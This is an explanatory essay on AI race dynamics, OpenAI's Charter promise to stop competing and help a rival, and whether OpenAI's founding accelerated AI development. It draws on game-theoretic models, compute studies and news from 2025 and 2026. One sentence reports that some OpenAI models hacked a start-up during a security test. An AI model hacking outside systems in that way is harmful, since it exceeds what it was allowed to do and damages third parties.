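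Regulation therefore helps when the risk is between 33% and 78%, where everybody would do better by being safe but competition rewards being unsafe. Above 78% teams are careful anyway, and below 33% rules only delay the benefits. The conclusion about risks below 33% is reasonable for a product that might fail and cost its maker money, but less so for AGI, because Han and his co-authors measure welfare by the average benefit to the developers. They also consider setbacks shared by competitors, but harm to everyone else could still justify rules at a much lower risk.

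Timing also matters in the model. If the prize is far away, the small rewards along the way matter more, and careful teams often do better. In 2017 Sutskever believed AGI might be only a few years off. Whether or not he was right, that belief would put OpenAI in the more dangerous case, where the prize is close. DeepMind's safety board had lapsed, so it was unlikely to catch anyone cutting safety.

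### If safety can help a team, and the race has no finish

Safety does not always slow a team down. In *AI arms race*, a 2017 LessWrong discussion of Armstrong's paper, a reader suggested that developers might need some safety for their AI to work well in the real world. ChatGPT, for example, later depended on a method for learning from human preferences that DeepMind and OpenAI had developed together. A team that can improve its product by making it safer has no reason to skip that work. The model applies better to precautions that only delay a team, such as the three years of verification that Hassabis suggested.

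There may also be no single winner. Contributors to Lawfare, a website about law and national security, argue that AI competition has no finish line, because rivals quickly copy new knowledge and users aren't strongly tied to the first product. If so, second place is worth much more than the model assumes, and teams have less reason to cut safety. But the founders of OpenAI plainly didn't believe this about AGI, and teams decide how much to cut safety based on the kind of race they believe they are in.

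Having several developers is not always reassuring, though. Emery-Xu and his co-authors find that teams take fewer precautions if the loser's AI can also cause a disaster, because each team bears the full burden of its own precautions but controls only part of the risk.

### More laboratories, more money and more openness

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) comes closest to addressing whether there should have been a second laboratory. In its model, firms divide their resources between speed and safety. When a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, more of it goes to speed and the risk of catastrophe rises. With enough firms, all of them keep racing even though each expects AGI to do the firm more harm than good. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), her university's public policy school, that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether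 or not it had joined the race, so it might as well try to win.

Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but when there are few firms it can also make AGI safer, because they spend some of the resources on safety. Donations to OpenAI are therefore hard to judge, since they might have both brought AGI sooner and made the laboratories more careful. OpenAI's founding divided resources among more laboratories, but it probably also increased the total, since some of its money would not otherwise have gone to AI research.

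In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) reaches a more hopeful result about openness than Bostrom did. If every laboratory publishes its discoveries immediately, none can get ahead by working faster, and each one's research makes every laboratory's AI more dangerous, including its own. Laboratories then slow down as much as they would under a common rule. Gan warns that in practice laboratories publish late and leave things out. Sutskever was already planning in 2016 to share less as AGI got closer, which would have ended this effect when it mattered most.

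In Gan's model, three racing laboratories take 18 months to get from AI that can automate programming to AI that surpasses top human experts, and 69 months if they follow a common rule. Gan took the 18 months from another group's scenario and adjusted his model to fit it. The 69 months depend on that choice and several others, so they are an illustration rather than a forecast.

### People in a simulated race

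In mathematical models, teams calculate their best move, but people often don't. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) put pairs of people in a simple race. In each round, a player could move one step safely or one and a half steps unsafely. Unsafe moves also paid more, but they increased the player's own chance of a setback, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

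The researchers' preregistered hypotheses failed. People chose the unsafe option about equally often whether the maximum risk was 60% or 90%, and their general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices. Looking at the data afterwards, the researchers found that players were more likely to choose the unsafe option if their opponent had just done so. Players who were behind also took more risks, but the evidence is weaker than the paper's title suggests, because the effect was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another.

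The result fits Musk's fear of falling behind, but the players risked only their own rewards. A laboratory's leaders might behave differently if they thought a mistake could kill everybody.

### Putting numbers on the two laboratories

Applying Armstrong's formula to DeepMind and OpenAI requires values for the lead and for enmity, and neither is in the records. If both were 0.3, the leader could take every precaution. If the lead was 0.1 and enmity was 0.9, the chance of disaster would be 89%. Either pair of guesses is defensible, even to someone who has read all the founders' emails.

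Nobody can check the answer against what happened, because neither laboratory built an AGI in these years and nobody measured how much safety either gave up. The models show how a race could lead careful people to take risks they would all prefer to avoid, but only evidence about particular precautions could show that this happened at DeepMind or OpenAI.

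## OpenAI's promise to stop competing

OpenAI adopted one precaution against racing. In its April 2018 Charter, it promised to stop competing in certain circumstances and help a rival finish building AGI. This stop-and-assist clause is three sentences long, under the heading "Long-term safety".

### What OpenAI promised

OpenAI said it feared that "late-stage AGI development" would become a race "without time for adequate safety precautions". The clause does not limit how fast a laboratory may hire or spend before that stage.

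OpenAI promised in its Charter that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before it did, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. The Charter doesn't define either adjective. A safety-conscious project presumably takes precautions, and a value-aligned one would use AGI for purposes OpenAI shares, such as benefiting everybody. A careful laboratory that meant to keep the benefits for its shareholders might be safety-conscious but not value-aligned.

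OpenAI left the specifics to case-by-case agreements but suggested that a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". It didn't say who would estimate that chance, or whether success meant building AGI or building it safely. Anyone outside a rival project would have to guess at its unpublished work, and the rival might exaggerate its progress to attract help or hide it to protect a lead.

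Later that April, Zilis told Musk that the Dota 2 program's sharp improvement was apparently making people at OpenAI worry that AGI would come sooner than they had thought, according to a message in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*.

The word "assisting" is just as open to interpretation. It could mean lending a few safety researchers or handing over all of OpenAI's staff and computers. OpenAI might close its own AGI research or merely stop trying to finish first.

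Altman had sent Musk a draft on 2 April 2018, the week before the planned release. After that, the only changes to the clause were to two hyphens and a numeral. A more important edit removed the word "creative" from the definition of AGI, which the draft had given as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable creative work. A program that surpassed people at research and design but couldn't do physical work might have met the draft's definition and failed the published one. Because the clause applies only when a project is close to AGI, this edit may have delayed the point at which OpenAI would have to stop competing, though there is no sign that anyone made it for that reason.

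Musk, who had left OpenAI in February, replied within an hour that the draft "sounds fine". The promise he approved might have required OpenAI to help DeepMind. He may have assumed that no project under Hassabis could count as value-aligned, or he may not have read the draft closely.

### Where the promise came from

Brockman had expressed the idea two months earlier, in his email to Musk of 31 January 2018. He wrote that OpenAI needed to communicate a "better red than dead" outlook, and that it was trying to build safe AGI but would not destroy the world to win a "down-to-the-wire race". "Better red than dead" is a Cold War slogan meaning that it is better to live under communism than to die in a nuclear war. In Brockman's version, a rival's victory presumably took the place of communist rule.

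Taken literally, the slogan goes further than the Charter. Someone who would rather be red than dead will give in even to an opponent he dislikes, while OpenAI promised to stop competing only with a project whose values it approved of.

Brockman listed this outlook among the things OpenAI needed in order to keep the moral high ground, so he was thinking partly about its reputation. But he was writing to Musk, a donor who had told him that afternoon that OpenAI was certain to fail against Google. Musk was unlikely to enjoy hearing that OpenAI might rather lose than have a close finish, which makes the statement more likely to be sincere.

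In the same email, Brockman proposed growing the staff from about 40 at the start of 2017 to 900 by the end of 2020. He evidently saw no contradiction between expanding that much to catch Google and refusing to race it at the end.

The Charter had other sources too. OpenAI said it had refined the strategy over two years with advice from people inside and outside the laboratory. At Asilomar in 2017, Hassabis had suggested that the leading developers might all pause to verify their systems. OpenAI's promise requires only one laboratory to stop competing, which gives the leader time to be careful.

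### Staying in front while promising to yield

Directly after the clause, the Charter commits OpenAI to being "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities", because policy work and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient. The two commitments are consistent, since OpenAI could try to lead until another project was close to building AGI and then help it. The promise would also matter only if OpenAI were near the front, because a laboratory far behind has little help to offer and its withdrawal would hardly affect the leader.

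Under the Charter, OpenAI would consider its mission fulfilled even if others built beneficial AGI, as long as its work had helped them. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, which argues that OpenAI must keep to its charitable purpose, quotes Brockman as saying that "our goal isn't to be the ones to build it".

In practice, OpenAI's commitment to stay at the cutting edge conflicts with its promise to stop competing. To stay at the cutting edge, it has to do the things that make a close race likely, and the promise has no effect until the race is nearly over. By then OpenAI would have a large staff who had joined to build AGI themselves. If OpenAI stays ahead, it will never have to keep the promise, because no other project will come close to AGI first. The Charter commits OpenAI to safety research but doesn't require it to slow down if it is leading and a rival is just behind.

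The clause also conflicts with OpenAI's original purpose, which was to be a counterweight so that Google would not control AGI alone. If OpenAI stopped competing with DeepMind as promised, that counterweight would disappear when it mattered most, and OpenAI's staff would be helping Google's laboratory finish. The result would be close to Hassabis's single-project plan. The founders could accept it only if they were confident that the project was "value-aligned", so the argument for yielding depends mostly on that undefined phrase.

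### Four test cases

If DeepMind had been close to AGI in late 2018, OpenAI's board would have decided whether it qualified for help under the Charter. In DeepMind's favour, its safety team wrote papers with OpenAI's, and Hassabis had publicly asked for cooperation on safety. But Google owned DeepMind, and Sutskever and Brockman had written a year earlier that they feared an AGI dictatorship under Hassabis. The board could have refused without breaking the Charter. DeepMind had no agreement with OpenAI, so it could hardly have forced the board to help. State attorneys general supervise charities, but they would have struggled to prove that the board was wrong about a rival's values.

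The clause works worst when two projects are equally close to AGI. If OpenAI and DeepMind each had a 60% chance of building it within two years, neither would have come close before the other, and OpenAI would have no clear duty to stop. Yet this is the kind of close race that OpenAI said it feared. If both had made the same promise, each could sincerely wait for the other to stop competing. And if two other laboratories were equally close to AGI and ahead of OpenAI, OpenAI would have to choose which one to help, and its help might decide which finished first.

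A rival may also refuse OpenAI's help. OpenAI could still stop competing, but the Charter doesn't specify whether it should. Something like this happened in November 2023, around the time OpenAI's board briefly removed Altman. According to the blogger Dubach, the board offered Dario Amodei, by then the head of Anthropic, the job of running OpenAI or a merger with Anthropic, and he declined both. This is weak evidence about the clause, because the board was dealing with a leadership crisis and there is no sign that it thought Anthropic was about to build AGI. But it shows that even a laboratory founded over safety concerns may not want to combine with a competitor.

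Laboratories may also disagree about who is safety-conscious. Fortune (2026) described a feud between the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic and asked how much they could be expected to cooperate on safety. Each company could find reasons to disqualify the other. Anthropic had dropped its commitment to hold back a model it didn't yet know how to make safe, even if no other company did the same, and OpenAI had removed explicit bans on military uses from its policies. But the two companies had sometimes tested each other's models before release, which gives them better evidence than reputation or friendship. The Charter doesn't appoint an outside judge, so OpenAI would decide whether a competitor qualified, and it could keep competing if it decided the competitor didn't.

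### When the promise would reduce the danger

In the race model, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the trailing team's enmity, up to a maximum of 1. Suppose, for example, that DeepMind is 0.1 ahead of OpenAI and 0.3 ahead of Facebook, and every team's enmity is 0.5.

| What OpenAI does | DeepMind's lead over its closest competitor | DeepMind's safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
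| Keeps competing | 0.1, over OpenAI | 0.2 | 80% |
| Stops competing | 0.3, over Facebook | 0.6 | 40% |
| Stops, and adds 0.2 to DeepMind's capability | 0.5, over Facebook | 1 | 0% |

If OpenAI stopped competing, the leading project would lose its closest competitor, and OpenAI's assistance would extend that project's lead over the next one. If Facebook were level with OpenAI, stopping alone would not help, because the leader would still have an equally close competitor.

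The promise could also lower enmity itself. A team that counts helping as success loses little when another team wins safely, so its enmity is close to 0 and it has no reason to cut safety to get ahead. This would work best if OpenAI thought well of a rival but wanted the credit or the money for itself. A public promise could then restrain OpenAI's ambition, because breaking it would damage its reputation with staff and supporters.

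The promise would do much less to stop a race driven by fear. If OpenAI's leaders believed that Hassabis would become a dictator, their enmity would be near 1, but they would also conclude that DeepMind wasn't value-aligned. The promise would then not apply, and OpenAI would keep racing against DeepMind, the rival it feared most.

For the promise to make DeepMind more cautious, DeepMind would also have to believe it. If DeepMind expected OpenAI to find a reason to keep competing, it would hurry anyway. OpenAI could have made the promise more believable by saying in advance that DeepMind qualified, or by naming an outsider to decide whether it did, but the Charter does neither.

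The promise might reduce competition once a project gets close to AGI. But it could also give laboratories another reason to hurry before then, because the first project to get close would gain the help of its nearest competitor.

### What happened to the promise

OpenAI restated the idea in March 2019, when it created its capped-profit company. In the draft announcement that Altman sent Musk, OpenAI said it was willing to merge with a value-aligned organisation to avoid a race that would make it hard to prioritise safety, even if investors received less or nothing. This was broader than the Charter, because the other organisation didn't have to be ahead of OpenAI or close to AGI. It was also weaker, because OpenAI said only that it was willing to merge, whereas the Charter committed it to stop competing.

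The new company's investors and employees had to sign agreements putting its obligation to the Charter before their financial interests. An operating agreement quoted in *What OpenAI told California's attorney general* also made the Charter's principles "take precedence over any obligation to generate a profit". These terms protected a board that wanted to keep the promise, since investors had already accepted that they might lose money. They gave rivals and the public no way to force an unwilling board to keep it.

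In 2023 OpenAI was still citing the clause as a safeguard. Its *Planning for AGI and beyond* mentions the clause alongside the cap on profits as part of a structure meant to give the company good incentives, and describes it as being about helping other organisations advance safety instead of racing with them late in AGI's development.

Investors' influence then grew. According to The Conversation's *OpenAI has deleted the word 'safely' from its mission*, OpenAI raised $6.6 billion in late 2024 on terms that would turn the money into debt unless it became a more traditional business without profit caps. In October 2025 it agreed on a new structure with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The non-profit became a foundation owning about a quarter of a public benefit corporation, a company that must consider society's interests as well as its shareholders', though its board decides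 how to weigh them. Two months later the Japanese conglomerate SoftBank completed a $41 billion investment, much of which it might lose if OpenAI stopped competing.

The foundation still controls the company, so its directors could in principle tell OpenAI to step aside. But *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign page critical of the company, pointed out in October 2026 that only two of the foundation's 11 directors were not also on the company's board. One of the two was Christiano, lead author of the 2017 paper with DeepMind, who had joined the month before. The nine who sit on both boards would have to weigh the promise against their duties to a company whose investors expect it to compete. Donors also seem poorly placed to enforce the promise. *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Tabios, 2026) put Musk's claim over OpenAI's founding promises at $150 billion, and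 he lost because he had sued too late.

In *Our principles*, published on 26 April 2026, Altman (2026) set out five principles for OpenAI's work: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. They don't include a promise to stop competing. The next day Euronews (2026) reported that OpenAI would no longer step aside for a safer project.

That reading is reasonable, but Altman neither repeated the clause nor withdrew it. He promised to be transparent about when, how and why OpenAI's principles changed, but did not explain why this one was missing. In June the Charter was still on OpenAI's website with the clause intact, while OpenAI (2026) told policymakers that the five new principles guided its work. The promise is therefore still official, but OpenAI's leaders no longer seem to plan around it.

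Altman kept part of the idea. He expected periods when OpenAI would need to work with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. This cooperation wouldn't require a rival to be ahead or OpenAI to give up its place.

His other writing that month suggests why he might no longer want the original promise. In a post on his personal blog, quoted by Euronews, he said that AGI has a "ring of power" that makes people do crazy things, and that the only answer was to share the technology widely so that nobody has the ring. By that reasoning, OpenAI shouldn't help even a careful rival to get it.

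Saying that OpenAI has abandoned the clause is different from saying that a rival has triggered it. To show that a rival has triggered it, a critic would have to establish that some project is close to AGI, ahead of OpenAI, and both safety-conscious and value-aligned, and OpenAI could dispute each of these points. Euronews also noted that OpenAI had been putting less emphasis on AGI, which makes the trigger harder to apply because it depends on that term.

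At the end of November 2026, OpenAI held that competition itself offers protection. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman wrote that competition "helps prevent a concentration of power". Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’* quotes them as wanting many companies to succeed instead of a race with one winner. They proposed shared safety standards so that a cautious company would not fall behind.

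According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), they also wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. Brockman told Musk something similar in 2018, but OpenAI now proposes a different remedy. Under the Charter, OpenAI would step aside for one trusted rival, and it could at least stop competing without anyone's permission. The 2026 proposal lets every company keep competing, but it will work only if the other companies accept the same limits.

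## Whether OpenAI's founding sped up AI development

If competition protects people from concentrated power, as Altman and Brockman argued in 2026, then founding OpenAI did some good. Critics think it did great harm by bringing advanced AI closer than it would otherwise have been. Their acceleration claim combines four statements:

1. OpenAI put money and talent into AI research that would otherwise have gone elsewhere.
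2. OpenAI made other laboratories hurry.
3. Dangerous AI systems have therefore arrived sooner, or will.
4. People would have used the lost time to make those systems safer.

OpenAI's founding could have brought dangerous systems closer either by adding to the effort spent on AI or by making other laboratories hurry, and a critic has to show only one of these. But the earlier arrival of such systems does harm only if people would have done something useful with the extra time. A critic also has to say what Altman, Musk and their researchers would have done instead of founding OpenAI, and nobody can observe that.

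### What Yudkowsky and Musk say

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute who has warned about AI for more than two decades, holds the harshest view. In 2021 he wrote on Twitter that nothing else Musk had done could make up for OpenAI's launch, which had destroyed a "nascent spirit of cooperation". He accused Musk of turning a shared danger into a quarrel over who would get AI. *How to think about and deal with OpenAI*, a LessWrong discussion of the post, also quotes his opinion that nothing else the people involved in the launch had done in their lives mattered by comparison.

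In another remark, recorded on the quotation site Quotewise, Yudkowsky said that a conference about the risk of an AI disaster had led to OpenAI, which he called "basically the worst possible way of doing anything". He thought the founders had misunderstood the problem by worrying that a secret elite might get AI, when the real trouble was that nobody knew how to build it properly. He probably meant a conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015. Altman suggested the laboratory to Musk four months later, but he gave Google as the reason.

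Yudkowsky objects to the loss of cooperation at least as much as the loss of time, so most of his criticism would apply even if OpenAI had brought AI forward by only a month.

Some cooperation existed before OpenAI's launch, since Musk had sat on DeepMind's safety board. Trust between the people who could have agreed to slow AI development probably declined after the launch, though that trust might have lapsed anyway because Google's leaders had shown so little sympathy for the board's concerns. Safety researchers at the two laboratories cooperated more, as their joint papers show.

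People in the LessWrong discussion also doubted that OpenAI had destroyed much cooperation. One was sceptical that much would have developed by 2021 without it. Another thought AI would be much harder to cooperate on than nuclear weapons, carbon emissions or vaccines, because it needed little capital, offered a large strategic advantage and changed fast. The point about capital no longer holds, but the other two do.

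Musk has since accepted part of the charge. In The Economist's *The full-length interview with Elon Musk* (23 July 2026), he said he had created OpenAI as a counterweight to Google and that Anthropic had then come out of OpenAI. "It seems like my actions have really accelerated AI," he said, adding that he hadn't intended this.

Elon Musk said in an interview that he hadn't meant to speed AI up. The News International's *Elon Musk says OpenAI was meant to challenge Google, not dominate AI* reported that he had hoped to slow the race down, but he didn't say so in the full interview or in the ten-minute version that *Elon Musk on AI* (2026) transcribes. His statement needs qualifying, because in 2016 he had urged OpenAI's leaders to hurry, regardless of how he expected other laboratories to respond.

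Musk added that "all roads lead to acceleration of AI", so he could either be sad about it or join in. If that is true, AI would have sped up without OpenAI, and his actions mattered less than he had just suggested. People's admissions against their own interest are usually good evidence, but this one also presents Musk as the cause of much of the industry. And he knows his own motives better than he knows what Google would have done without him.

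Musk also doesn't share Yudkowsky's view that the acceleration was a disaster. He told The Economist that even if there were a stop button, people probably shouldn't press it, because the most likely outcome was abundance for all. The Economist's *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity* pointed out that this optimism serves his interests, since he sells AI and is building robots. MyJoyOnline noted that he recorded the interview the day before OpenAI revealed that some of its models had hacked a start-up during a security test.

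### If nobody had founded OpenAI

Most of OpenAI's researchers would have worked on AI somewhere else. According to Musk, he and Hassabis competed for Sutskever in 2015, with Hassabis trying to keep him at Google (Fortune, 2023). Had he stayed, Sutskever would have had many more processors than OpenAI could offer, and his research might have gone faster at first. His move to OpenAI did not increase the total number of AI researchers.

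Altman and Brockman are better examples of added effort, because neither was an AI researcher. Some of the donations were probably new money for the field too, but OpenAI spent only about $80 million in 2017 and 2018 together, roughly a fifteenth of what DeepMind spent.

Researchers who change employers can still change the pace of AI development if the new employer lets them try something the old one would have refused. *How to think about the AI gods* (VandeHei, 2026) summarises a book by the journalist Kevin Roose about Hassabis, Altman and Amodei. In this account, Hassabis deeply distrusted scaling laws, formulas that predict how much a model will improve with more data and compute. He expected scientists and world leaders to oversee AI in a laboratory, and the public to see it only once the big problems were solved. If Hassabis had led the only serious AGI project, large language models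 might have come later. But Google Brain, which he did not run, had its own language researchers.

*OpenAI makes humanity less safe* argued that if DeepMind and OpenAI were working on something directly relevant to superintelligence, OpenAI's "very existence" made an arms race more likely. But their methods might reach a dead end long before superintelligence, in which case the rivalry would have wasted effort without bringing it closer. OpenAI's work on games and its work on language could have had very different effects.

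Another reply is that a race was coming anyway. One person in the LessWrong discussion thought OpenAI had made the race worse, but conceded that more AGI laboratories would plausibly have appeared before the most dangerous period, and that founding OpenAI might not have been bad if an arms race was inevitable. The same person thought it would have been about as bad, or slightly worse, if OpenAI had come first and Musk had then founded DeepMind. On that view, the harm comes mainly from having a second laboratory rather than from OpenAI's particular faults.

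A single company might also have given the world less warning. Another participant imagined that DeepMind, which had more resources, had been first to release GPT-3, the large language model that OpenAI released in 2020. If making such a model much bigger is enough to produce AGI, DeepMind could have gone from the discovery to AGI faster than OpenAI, leaving people less time to prepare. When a poorer laboratory makes a discovery early, it can give people more time to prepare, but only if richer laboratories don't immediately copy it.

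### Computing power before and after 2015

If OpenAI had sped up the whole field by 2018, the effect might show in the amount of compute that laboratories used. In May 2018 Amodei and his colleague Danny Hernandez published *AI and Compute*, OpenAI's study of the largest training runs since 2012. They found that compute had grown more than 300,000-fold between AlexNet, an image-recognition program from 2012, and AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind presented in October 2017. It had doubled about every 3.5 months, a figure OpenAI later corrected to 3.4.

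Amodei and Hernandez attributed the growth mainly to researchers who found ways to use more chips at once and were willing to pay for them. Better chips contributed much less, since their traditional rate of improvement, a doubling every two years, would have increased compute only about sevenfold.

This growth began three years before OpenAI existed, and Google and DeepMind carried out the largest runs in the study. OpenAI's one-on-one Dota program used far less compute than AlphaGo Zero. Sutskever was therefore trying to join a trend that other laboratories had started when he requested these sums in his 2017 memos.

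Later research found slower growth. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla et al., 2022) used a larger set of systems and estimated that compute had doubled about every six months since the early 2010s. It also identified a group of unusually large models, starting in late 2015, whose compute doubled about every ten months.

That new group starts with AlphaGo, which had already beaten Fan Hui when OpenAI launched in December 2015. Google's laboratories built most of the other very large systems of the next two years. Neither study contains a change before 2018 that OpenAI's founding explains well.

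The corrected growth rate also affects how much a rivalry could matter, because the same increase in model size saves more time when compute normally grows more slowly. Suppose competition leads a laboratory to train a model four times as large as it otherwise would have at that date, which is two doublings. The model arrives about seven months early if compute normally doubles every 3.4 months, a year early if it doubles every six months, and 20 months early if it doubles every ten months.

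Some people reply that a delay would only have led to faster progress later. Chips would have kept improving even if nobody trained large models on them. Once somebody did, researchers might have rushed through several sizes of model that they would otherwise have studied one at a time.

*AI and Compute* gives a rough idea of how big this effect could be. Chips would still have improved sevenfold during a five-year pause in building larger models, but the rest of the 300,000-fold growth in compute came largely from spending more and learning to use many chips together. Investors could have supplied the money quickly once the pause ended, while engineers would still have needed time to learn the techniques. A delay would probably have made later progress faster, but not fast enough to cancel the whole delay.

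### The transformer and the first GPT

OpenAI's early language research is better evidence than its spending that its founding sped up AI development. That research depended on the transformer, a neural network for processing language that eight Google researchers introduced in June 2017 in *Attention Is All You Need*. Many earlier networks read a sentence one word at a time and had to finish each step before starting the next. A transformer compares all the words in a passage with each other at once and calculates how much each should influence the others. GPUs can do these calculations in parallel, which made much larger language models practical.

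OpenAI had been working on another part of the recipe. In April 2017 Alec Radford, Rafal Józefowicz and Sutskever described a network they had trained to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon reviews. The training used no labels showing which reviews were favourable, but one of the network's units had learned to track whether a review was positive or negative. The result suggested that a program could learn something about meaning just by predicting text.

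Radford, Sutskever and two colleagues combined this approach with the transformer in June 2018. They trained a model to predict the next word in thousands of unpublished books, then trained it briefly on labelled examples of particular tasks, such as answering questions. The model, now called GPT-1, beat the best previous results on nine of the twelve datasets they tried. The later GPT models behind ChatGPT descend from it.

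OpenAI was probably not far ahead of everyone else. In January 2018, Google researchers had published a form of the transformer, similar to OpenAI's, that wrote articles in the style of Wikipedia. Other groups had trained models on ordinary text and reused what the models learned for other tasks. That October, Google presented BERT, a transformer that also learned from large amounts of unlabelled text and outperformed GPT-1. If Radford had never joined OpenAI, somebody would probably have combined the same ideas within a year or so. It is less certain that they would have kept making the model larger or risked a laboratory's future on it.

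BERT, which Google built outside DeepMind, is also one of the few signs from these years that OpenAI influenced Google's research. Google made one version the same size as GPT-1 so that it could compare the two. But researchers routinely compare their work with the best published model, and there is no sign that Google brought BERT forward to beat OpenAI.

OpenAI's founders wanted to expand because of DeepMind, but GPT-1 needed little of that expansion. OpenAI had owned 600 GPUs the summer before, and it trained GPT-1 on eight for a month. AlphaGo Zero had used more than a thousand times as much compute as GPT-1. The founders were hurrying to compete with DeepMind at self-play in games while a few of their colleagues were making a more important advance in language.

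There is good evidence that OpenAI sped up its own work between 2015 and 2018 and some evidence that it influenced language research elsewhere, but little evidence that it had brought dangerous systems much closer by then. The founders' wish to keep up with Google mattered more later, when it contributed to the creation of the capped-profit company in 2019, which raised the money for GPT-3 and ChatGPT.

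### ChatGPT and Anthropic

The evidence that OpenAI sped up AI development is much stronger for the period after ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Rosa Del Mar (2026) summarised an interview in which Mallaby said Hassabis felt his rivals had "parked the tanks on our front lawn". DeepMind and Anthropic had been reluctant to release chatbots that might produce abuse or falsehoods. OpenAI had fewer inhibitions, and its rivals thought this opportunistic and unfair. DeepMind had been holding back a product partly out of caution, and OpenAI's release made it feel that it was at war.

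Without OpenAI there would have been no ChatGPT, so this haste is a consequence of the founding in a broad sense. But OpenAI's leaders could have kept it a small non-profit, declined Microsoft's money or kept the chatbot private. Blaming the 2015 launch for everything that followed treats their later decisions as inevitable. It would be fairer to say that OpenAI's leaders did much more to start a race in 2022 than the founders did by creating an organisation capable of starting one.

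The LessWrong discussion of 2021 already contained a similar mixture of early and late causes. One person argued that OpenAI had:

- encouraged the belief that AI researchers should make their work available to everyone
- left the world with two leading AGI laboratories to coordinate instead of one
- made scaling laws and the methods behind GPT public, which drew in competitors and investors

The first two effects date from OpenAI's founding, though Google and others were already publishing much of their research. The last dates mostly from 2019 and 2020. It probably did the most to speed up development, because companies with large computers learned from it how to use them.

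Musk also counts Anthropic among the effects of founding OpenAI, but he explains the split differently from Mallaby, who told Mounk that Anthropic's founders wanted a safer laboratory. Musk told The Economist that they left because they didn't trust Altman and would otherwise still be at OpenAI. If so, Anthropic exists because of how Altman ran OpenAI, which nobody could have foreseen in 2015.

Without OpenAI, some of the researchers who later founded Anthropic might have stayed at Google, and so might Sutskever. OpenAI's founding may therefore have made Anthropic possible. Whether that was harmful depends partly on whether Anthropic made AI safer, sped up its development, or both.

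### Whether people would have used the time

Even a large acceleration would have done little harm to safety if nobody had been ready to use the lost time. Both laboratories had very small safety teams in 2017, so a one-year delay in AI's arrival would have given a handful of researchers another year to study weak systems. If, as Amodei suspected, some of the hardest problems could only be worked on once AGI was close, the extra year would not have solved them.

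Safety work might be far more useful late in AI development, when there would be more researchers and they could test their ideas on powerful systems. A year lost in 2017 could still shorten that late period if it brought the whole schedule forward. But it would have done no harm if researchers later had the same number of years with dangerous systems, starting a year earlier. The critics need evidence that the rivalry shortened the period when safety work was most useful. A race in which nobody can pause would shorten that period even if it had begun no earlier.

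OpenAI also produced some of the safety research that the critics want more time for, including the 2017 paper on learning from human preferences. A participant in the LessWrong discussion replied that OpenAI's safety researchers could probably have found jobs at DeepMind. That reply is reasonable, but it also weakens the argument that OpenAI sped up AI development, because many of the people who made OpenAI's models more capable might have done the same work at DeepMind too.

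### How people use the history in arguments about pace

People often warned about races in the debates of 2025 and 2026, but few of their arguments depended on what DeepMind and OpenAI did before 2019. Russell's testimony at the 2026 trial about the advantage of being first gave a reason to expect competition whether or not OpenAI had hurried. Musk's testimony did concern the early years. According to Slashdot's *Musk Testifies OpenAI Was Created As Nonprofit To Counter Google*, he told the jury that he had wanted a non-profit, open-source alternative to Google. This was evidence of why he founded OpenAI, but it didn't show whether OpenAI sped up AI development.

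Hassabis told the CBS programme *60 Minutes* in April 2025 that the racing was good for progress but might lead some developers to cut corners on safety. In July 2026 he proposed that the American government set up a self-regulatory body through which AI companies would test their models for dangers. He had asked for something similar at Asilomar in 2017, but he bases his case for a regulator on how fast companies are moving now. VandeHei described him as "forced to sprint in a race he didn't want". That description fits his reaction to ChatGPT far better than it fits DeepMind's calm in 2016.

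Amodei's September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for outside evaluators inside the laboratories, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. The news agency ANI reported that Altman agreed and promised to match Anthropic's commitment to such evaluators, while Musk wrote that "Dario is right". According to ETV Bharat, Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary. A person's view of how OpenAI's founding affected the pace of AI doesn't determine whether they support Amodei's proposals or trust companies to keep to them.

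The history is more relevant to Amodei's own company, Anthropic. VandeHei described him as a man who believes he is building the equivalent of the atomic bomb and must get there before reckless people do. That belief resembles the counterweight argument and has the same weakness, because Anthropic might make OpenAI hurry, however careful Anthropic's founders are. Amodei could answer that the other companies will race whatever Anthropic does, and that an agreement to slow down needs at least one leading company to propose it. That answer depends on there being several rich competitors, as there were in 2026, whereas there were fewer in 2015.

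### Whether the rivalry did some good

Others draw the opposite lesson from the same history. Windows Central's *OpenAI started as a "countervailing force" to Google* asked whether Musk and Altman had spoiled DeepMind's plans to control AGI. It reported former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo's claim that Hassabis had planned to be an "AGI dictator". The founders' published emails don't support a claim that strong, since they express only a fear of what Hassabis might do. A critic could add that DeepMind's plan to separate from Google would have left Hassabis with more power.

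A second laboratory had some value even if Hassabis did not want to be a dictator. A single company could misuse its power under a later owner or make a mistake that no competitor was in a position to notice. Musk applied this argument in July 2026, when he proposed that leading laboratories, including Chinese ones, spend a week or two inspecting each other's new models before release and warn governments about any danger the developer had failed to fix. He thought competitors would have the knowledge to find faults and a reason to report them.

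His plan would use rivalry as a safeguard, but rivalry could also undermine it. A company might exaggerate a fault to delay a competitor, or keep quiet about one in the hope that the competitor would do the same. The laboratories would also have to trust each other with unreleased models. DeepMind and OpenAI had no such arrangement from 2015 to 2018, so we can't judge from their history whether it would work.

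Some supporters of competition also think that faster AI is good in itself. If AI will cure diseases and make people much richer, every year of delay does harm. If Musk was right to expect abundance, OpenAI did good by speeding up AI, even though he hadn't intended it to. Yudkowsky would answer that the benefits are worthless if nobody survives to enjoy them. The two sides could therefore disagree about whether the acceleration was good even if they agreed on how many months OpenAI saved.

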